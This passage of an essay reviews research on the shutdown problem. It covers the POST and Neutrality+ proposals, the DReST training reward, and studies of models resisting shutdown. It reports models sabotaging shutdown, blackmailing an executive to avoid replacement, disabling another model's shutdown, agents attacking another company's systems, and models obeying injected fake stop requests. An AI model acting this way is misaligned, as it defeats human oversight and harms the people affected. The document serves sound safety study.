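POST covers choices between trajectories of known length. In the real world, an agent that hides its off switch only changes the probability of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for such cases, which he calls Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the rule formally. If options X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

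Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory turns out to have length l, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths.

For example, an agent collects 10 coins if it is shut down early and 20 if it is shut down late. It can spend one coin to disable its off switch, which lowers the probability of an early shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Ordinary expected value | Sum under Neutrality+ |
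|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 11 | 30 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser should disable the switch, because that makes the 20-coin case much more likely. But disabling it leaves the agent with one coin fewer however long it runs, so the neutral agent should leave the switch alone.

This agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down, whereas the compensated agent acts as if it will never be shut down. Suppose that by tidying up its work, it would lose 1 coin if shutdown came late and gain 3 if shutdown came early. It should then tidy up, so it has reason to prepare for an early shutdown.

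Whether an agent that satisfies POST will not resist shutdown depends on further conditions. Thornley and colleagues name three of them. They use "lottery" to mean an option whose outcome is uncertain.

- If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts: if the agent has no preference between two lotteries, it would rather not pay to move probability from one to the other.
- Maximality: the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among those that remain.
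- Resisting Shutdown is Costly: for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same lengths possible, is at least as good for each length and is better for at least one.

Thornley and colleagues support the first condition by comparing the agent to someone who chooses to make a decision by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. That person could have picked an option directly for free. The researchers expect training to teach advanced agents not to waste resources like this, but they describe their argument as somewhat speculative.

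The third condition can fail in some situations. If the agent gained a coin by disabling the switch instead of losing one, the sums would be 32 for disabling it and 30 for leaving it alone, so even the neutral agent should disable it. A safely interruptible agent has the same weakness when the button that disables its interruptions lies on its shortest path.

### A reward that encourages random lengths

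To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times. Each game is a mini-episode, and a series of them is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose, so an agent that collects this maximum earns the same reward at every length before the multiplier is applied.

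Suppose there are two lengths, short and long, and λ is 0.9. The table gives the multiplier for each choice.

| Mini-episode | Earlier choices | Multiplier for short | Multiplier for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Short | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | Short, short | 0.900 | 1.111 |
| 3 | Short, long | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Repeating a length lowers the reward for choosing it again. In a series of 64 mini-episodes with perfect play, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a total reward of about 19, while one that tossed a fair coin each time would earn about 67 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could vary the length according to a plan. The designers prevent this by making all the mini-episodes look the same, so the agent can vary the length only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected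 DReST return chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

### Experiments with DReST

Thornley and colleagues tested the DReST reward in small gridworlds. In their main example, a mini-episode lasts 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. They trained 10 agents with DReST and 10 with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin, for 131,072 mini-episodes each. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the most valuable coin they could reach in either case.

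Cullen and colleagues then tested whether agents would behave this way in new gridworlds. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 others with larger coin values.

Both studies measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

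| Test | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gridworld | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| New descriptions, language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents in the new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those gridworlds. The networks learned to be useful about as quickly with DReST as without it, but the language model took significantly longer to reach maximum usefulness with DReST.

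The divisor m could be hard to set outside a gridworld, because a designer may not know how much an agent could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left it out of a second experiment, where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the less common length about 11 per cent of the time. They argue that a rough estimate of m would be enough, and that a lower λ would allow a rougher one.

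### Does random choice carry over to real shutdowns?

An agent trained to choose at random between trajectory lengths might also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent chooses between lotteries, and that POST and the other conditions imply it won't give up anything to resist shutdown in those choices.

In a small test, Cullen and colleagues gave language models 100 prompts, each with two options. One option had a higher expected reward but involved influencing a human overseer and reduced oversight. The other kept the oversight and had a higher reward for a given length. Models trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for DReST models.

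DReST clearly made a difference, but 47 per cent is about what random choice would produce. If both options left the same lengths possible, an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would have kept the oversight every time. The result is therefore more consistent with a model that has learned to randomise than with one that has learned not to give something up to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test directly whether agents trained to satisfy POST follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain.

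### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. But Thornley and colleagues conclude that the tax was small in their gridworlds, because DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary agents.

The measure of usefulness leaves out the reward an agent loses by sometimes taking the shorter route. In the main example, an ordinary agent that always takes the long route collects a coin worth 3, while a DReST agent that takes each route half the time collects 2.5 on average, or 17 per cent less. Both can score 1 for usefulness, because the measure compares each agent only with the most it could have collected on a route of the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that always took the long route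 would violate POST. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the everyday notion of usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ would be useful in the everyday sense too, because it would pursue its goals like a maximiser that can't affect when it is shut down. They haven't yet tested this argument.

Thorstad also asks for less than neutrality. He wants an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe to shut down on request and not to prevent the request. He doesn't count it as a fault if such an agent encourages people to shut it down. He also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. His example is his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting found on a walk but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running and still stop when told to.

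POST is meant as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so training has to instil it even when it fails to instil the right goals. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that teaching neutrality might be as hard as teaching good goals. They think it should be easier, because neutrality is simple and a trainer can reward it accurately just by observing how long each trajectory lasts. To reward an agent for respecting human preferences, a trainer would first have to work out what those preferences were.

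## Do trained agents value reward, and do they resist shutdown?

DReST rewards an agent for varying the length of its runs, in the hope that training will give it a particular pattern of preferences. No reward can guarantee this, because a reward changes the agent during training, but the trained agent may not want the reward or anything else.

### What a reward does to a policy

Take a CartPole policy that consists of four weights. It multiplies each of the game's four numbers by a weight, adds up the results to get a score h, and pushes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, goes back over the pushes after each episode. For every push to the right, it changes each weight by

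learning rate × G × (1 − p) × x,

where G is the return from that push onwards and x is the number that the weight multiplies. For a push to the left, −p replaces 1 − p.

Suppose all the weights start at 0, the pole's angle is 0.1 radians, the agent pushes right and the return is 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for the angle rises by 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1. If the return had been 40, the weight would have risen by 0.2. The algorithm uses the return only to set the size of this change. The policy never receives the return as an input, so deleting the reward from the program after training would not change how the cart moves.

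Although CartPole's two rewards imply different choices about an off switch worth zero, two students could train with them and end up with the same four weights. Their programs would then behave identically beside any switch. Neither program can choose whether to be shut down, because its only outputs are "left" and "right". If someone added "press the switch" as a third output, whether the policy used it would depend on weights that training had never adjusted.

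In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner concludes that even very capable trained policies probably won't be "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward anywhere, so the absence of a reward input doesn't settle the question for larger networks. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world.

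We can't use CartPole to determine whether an agent is a reward optimizer in this sense, because under the default reward every step of balancing earns a point. We would need a situation in which balancing the pole and earning reward require different actions, and training on the ordinary game never includes one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles competently, but it was heading for something nobody had meant to reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

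The agent's behaviour in training gives no more reason to say that it wanted to go right than that it wanted the coin, though the experiment is sometimes described as if it had secretly wanted to go right all along. Perhaps neither description fits a network that had never had to choose between the two. Likewise, if an agent that learned to balance a pole later protects its off switch, or presses it, we will have learned only how its training generalised.

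### Agents that do pursue reward

Some agents use reward when they choose their actions. For example, a CartPole program might simulate pushing the cart left and right, look ten steps ahead, and pick the push with the higher predicted total reward. Changing its reward function would change its behaviour at once, with no further training. If we add an off switch, the program also has to assign a number to the branch in which the simulation stops, so the earlier arithmetic about zeros and offsets applies to it directly.

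People disagree about how many agents are like this. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer known as gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about which algorithms matter, since Turner's note already excludes agents that plan with a model. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent aims for from the measure that scores its success. Once an agent's training has stopped, only the states it aims for still guide its behaviour. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, as people do, pursues its aims while learning continues to change them, so they may keep shifting towards whatever earns reward.

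Large language models could come to seek reward by another route. Developers first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, often with an automated grader that scores the model's work. A model that knows it is in training can form an idea of this grader and aim for a high score instead of what the designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls such a model a "reward-seeker", a term taken from Carlsmith (2023), Hebbar (2025), and Mallen and Shlegeris (2025). It also reports that intermediate versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without being prompted to. This shows that the models' reasoning involves the idea of a grader, but not that they would give up the task for the score, which Turner's definition requires.

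An incident in July 2026 suggests the same thing. During an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) quotes the independent investigators' finding that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents plainly took an interest in how they were scored, although the scorer graded an evaluation and was not necessarily the source of any training reward.

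Even a pure reward-seeker might either resist shutdown or accept it, depending on how it expects interrupted runs to be scored. Suppose it expects to finish its task and score 1 with a probability of 0.8, and to score 0 otherwise. If it thinks the grader gives an interrupted run 0, obeying an order to stop lowers its expected score by 0.8. If it thinks the grader gives 1 for obeying, stopping raises its expected score by 0.2. If the developers discard interrupted runs, stopping has no score to compare with continuing, so reward leaves the choice undefined, as it does in CartPole.

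### Palisade's experiments

Researchers can test language models for shutdown resistance because, unlike a pole-balancing policy, these models can understand a message about shutdown and act on it. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known tests in 2025. They gave a model a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut the computer down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

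In an early round of testing, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. The full study covered thirteen models and, according to Perez, more than 100,000 runs. Thorstad gives resistance rates of 88 to 95 per cent for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, when the instructions did not tell them to accept shutdown.

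Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown to the user's message reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to 0 for GPT-5. Grok 4's behaviour varied greatly with the instructions it received.

| Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |
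| Allow it, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and is supposed to outrank what the user types. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* presents the rise to 97 per cent as a response to stricter wording, but News Ghana connects it with moving the instruction to the system prompt. That fits Perez's account that the move made models consistently more likely to resist. The result is hard to square with any of the explanations, since a model that wanted to survive and a model that only wanted to finish its maths should both have been at least as willing to obey the more authoritative instruction.

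The models resisted shutdown more often when the researchers told them they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. A wish to survive could explain this, but so could caring only about the maths problems, which a model might still finish after a pause but not after a permanent shutdown.

Palisade's preferred explanation, given in a public update reported by Live Science, is that some models probably learned during reinforcement learning to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. The researchers added that this needed further work, and that neither survival behaviour nor ambiguous instructions could be the whole explanation.

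Thorstad is sceptical that we can learn much about dangerous situations from such results, because the task involved no significant harm, the evidence comes from a single task in a single study, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. The last point holds only for the runs in which the researchers told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted most of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose.

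### Ambiguous instructions

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published a reanalysis, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They rebuilt the maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. Runs in which the model investigated before complying, or tried to submit its answers early, counted as failures, so the reanalysis's failure rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

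| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply | 84% |
| Told that complying comes before the task | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The third version also told Gemini to keep making requests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added this second clarification because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, even in the DeepMind version of the test, possibly in part because Palisade's didn't explain how to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

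Gemini's reasoning supports the idea that it was confused. In a third of its failures under the original instructions, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That share was 89 per cent among the fewer failures that remained after the advance instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare Gemini to someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early. The player might well assume the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

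They conclude that this test provides little evidence of a survival drive, which is a weaker claim than that no such drive exists. The test could have missed a weak preference, since even after 1,000 compliant runs the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. More importantly, the test combined the threat of replacement with instructions that had already removed all resistance, so it could not reveal a preference too weak to override those instructions. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would have been a more sensitive test.

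In the discussion of the reanalysis, one critic argued that it missed the point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following the same reasoning that would lead it to avoid shutdown with almost any other goal. The critic thought it made no difference whether the model had to work this out afresh in each session. One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal, because designers can override a goal that comes from the prompt by adding a higher-priority rule there, whereas instructions may not override a goal that the model carries from one context to the next.

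The researcher seems right about what the maths test measured. But the critic seems right that people worry about the resistance itself, since knowing that a program resists out of diligence is little help to someone trying to switch it off. The reason it resists does affect what she should do about it, and the fall in Grok 4's resistance from 67 to 2 per cent suggests that a sufficiently clear rule can work. Nobody has shown that such rules would hold in situations their writers had not foreseen, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda say their wording isn't a general solution.

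### Taking the task away

In the last version of the DeepMind test, the models had already submitted their answers, so resisting shutdown could keep them running but not help them finish the task. All three complied every time, which is evidence against a survival preference strong enough to make them defy a request.

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", also from 2025, reached a different conclusion. It placed models in a fictional company, where they learned from emails that an executive planned to shut them down or replace them. The emails also contained compromising information about him. Perez reports that five leading models used it to blackmail him in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In another version, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement would share their goals. Most models still blackmailed him, so an unfinished task can't explain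 the behaviour there.

The resistance may not come from a survival drive either. According to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind work, some models reasoned that they had served the company well and that losing them would harm it. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement's goals, and some just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. The models' instructions may matter more than any of these. A user told the DeepMind models to shut down, while Anthropic's models found out about a plan to replace them and had no instruction to accept it.

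In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had a history of good relations. A preference for its own survival doesn't explain that. A separate Google DeepMind team found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, and that business users almost never write such prompts. Dawn Song, one of Potter's co-authors, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. Models may treat the loss of a colleague as a harm to prevent, or they may reproduce a familiar kind of story, and we can't tell which from a high rate in one constructed scenario.

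### Rates in 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models newer than those in the 2025 tests, using a method that can turn almost any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut a recorded run short, insert a request to stop and see what the model does next. Their program blocks any further work, so nothing happens if the model carries on.

A model may have good reason to ignore such a request, because an attacker could have written it. The researchers therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (typing commands to a computer) and SWE-chat (recordings of real developers working with coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests in total, using six wordings of the request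 and ten points of interruption.

The table's first three columns of figures show the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to obey. The fourth column comes from a smaller set of tests without the signature check. For the last column, the researchers hid 32 false requests in files and data that the model would read during a task, so a model that stopped made a mistake.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a false request |
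|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The table's figures for Grok, 93 per cent and less than 1 per cent, come from different tests, so they don't show that its resistance fell. Palisade gave its models a chance to interfere with a shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues recorded only whether a model stopped when asked. Biyani and colleagues would count a model as fully compliant even if it talked its operator out of sending the request.

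The last two columns show why a low rate of disobedience isn't always good. Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but it obeyed only one false request. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine request and most of the false ones. Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

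Perez cites a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues that also found a moderate rate. In everyday scenarios with no pressure deliberately added, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown in 15.8 per cent of the relevant cases. They misbehaved more often, in 26 per cent of cases, when doing so would save them effort.

### Reasons for carrying on

The wording of the requests gives some evidence about motives. Only one of the six, the "scheduled shutdown", told the model that its own instance would end. It produced the highest rate of disobedience on Terminal-Bench, 6.4 per cent, but the rate for a production emergency was 6.1 per cent. On SWE-chat the highest rate, 2.7 per cent, came from a plain request to stop and not continue the task, which contained no threat to the model. Disobedience was lowest on all three sources when the request said that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would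 use the work. A motive to finish useful work should produce this pattern, but a motive to survive might too, because a cancelled task doesn't imply that the model itself will stop running.

If agents resist shutdown to protect their reward, they should resist more when the request comes near the end of a task. With a reward of 1 for finishing and γ of 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.37 for an agent that needs 100 more steps and 0.95 for one that needs five. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the run to 1.2 per cent in the last, and more of the late refusals mentioned that the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent. Qwen often dismissed early requests as suspicious, but did so much less with later ones.

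Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons models gave for disobeying. On Terminal-Bench, models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of the disobedient replies, though few of them used the tool that would have let them check, and they put the task first in 22 per cent. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason and most simply went on working. Some models misread the request. Kimi, told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, concluded that it had to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

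On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the disobedient replies came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its source can't explain them. Kimi once verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its completed work was still "unsubmitted". But in nearly a fifth of the disobedient replies on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, so some of what the test counts as resistance is closer to a mistake in selecting the action.

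The models gave these explanations themselves, and a model's account of its behaviour can be wrong. Questionnaires have the same problem. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) measures how often a small model answers that it would rather be kept running, and warns that such an answer doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention to survive.

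Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other models judged how much the transcripts looked like evaluations, giving those from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts from real use. Four of the seven models never disobeyed on SWE-chat, so at least in this comparison, making the test look more real didn't reveal hidden resistance.

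All the goals in these tests came from the prompt, as in the DeepMind maths test. Biyani and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a bad goal. If such a model resisted shutdown when it had no task and had received a clear, verified order to stop, neither ambiguity nor an unfinished task could explain it. Even then, the researchers would have to find out whether the model was resisting shutdown as an end in itself or as a means to the goal they had trained into it.
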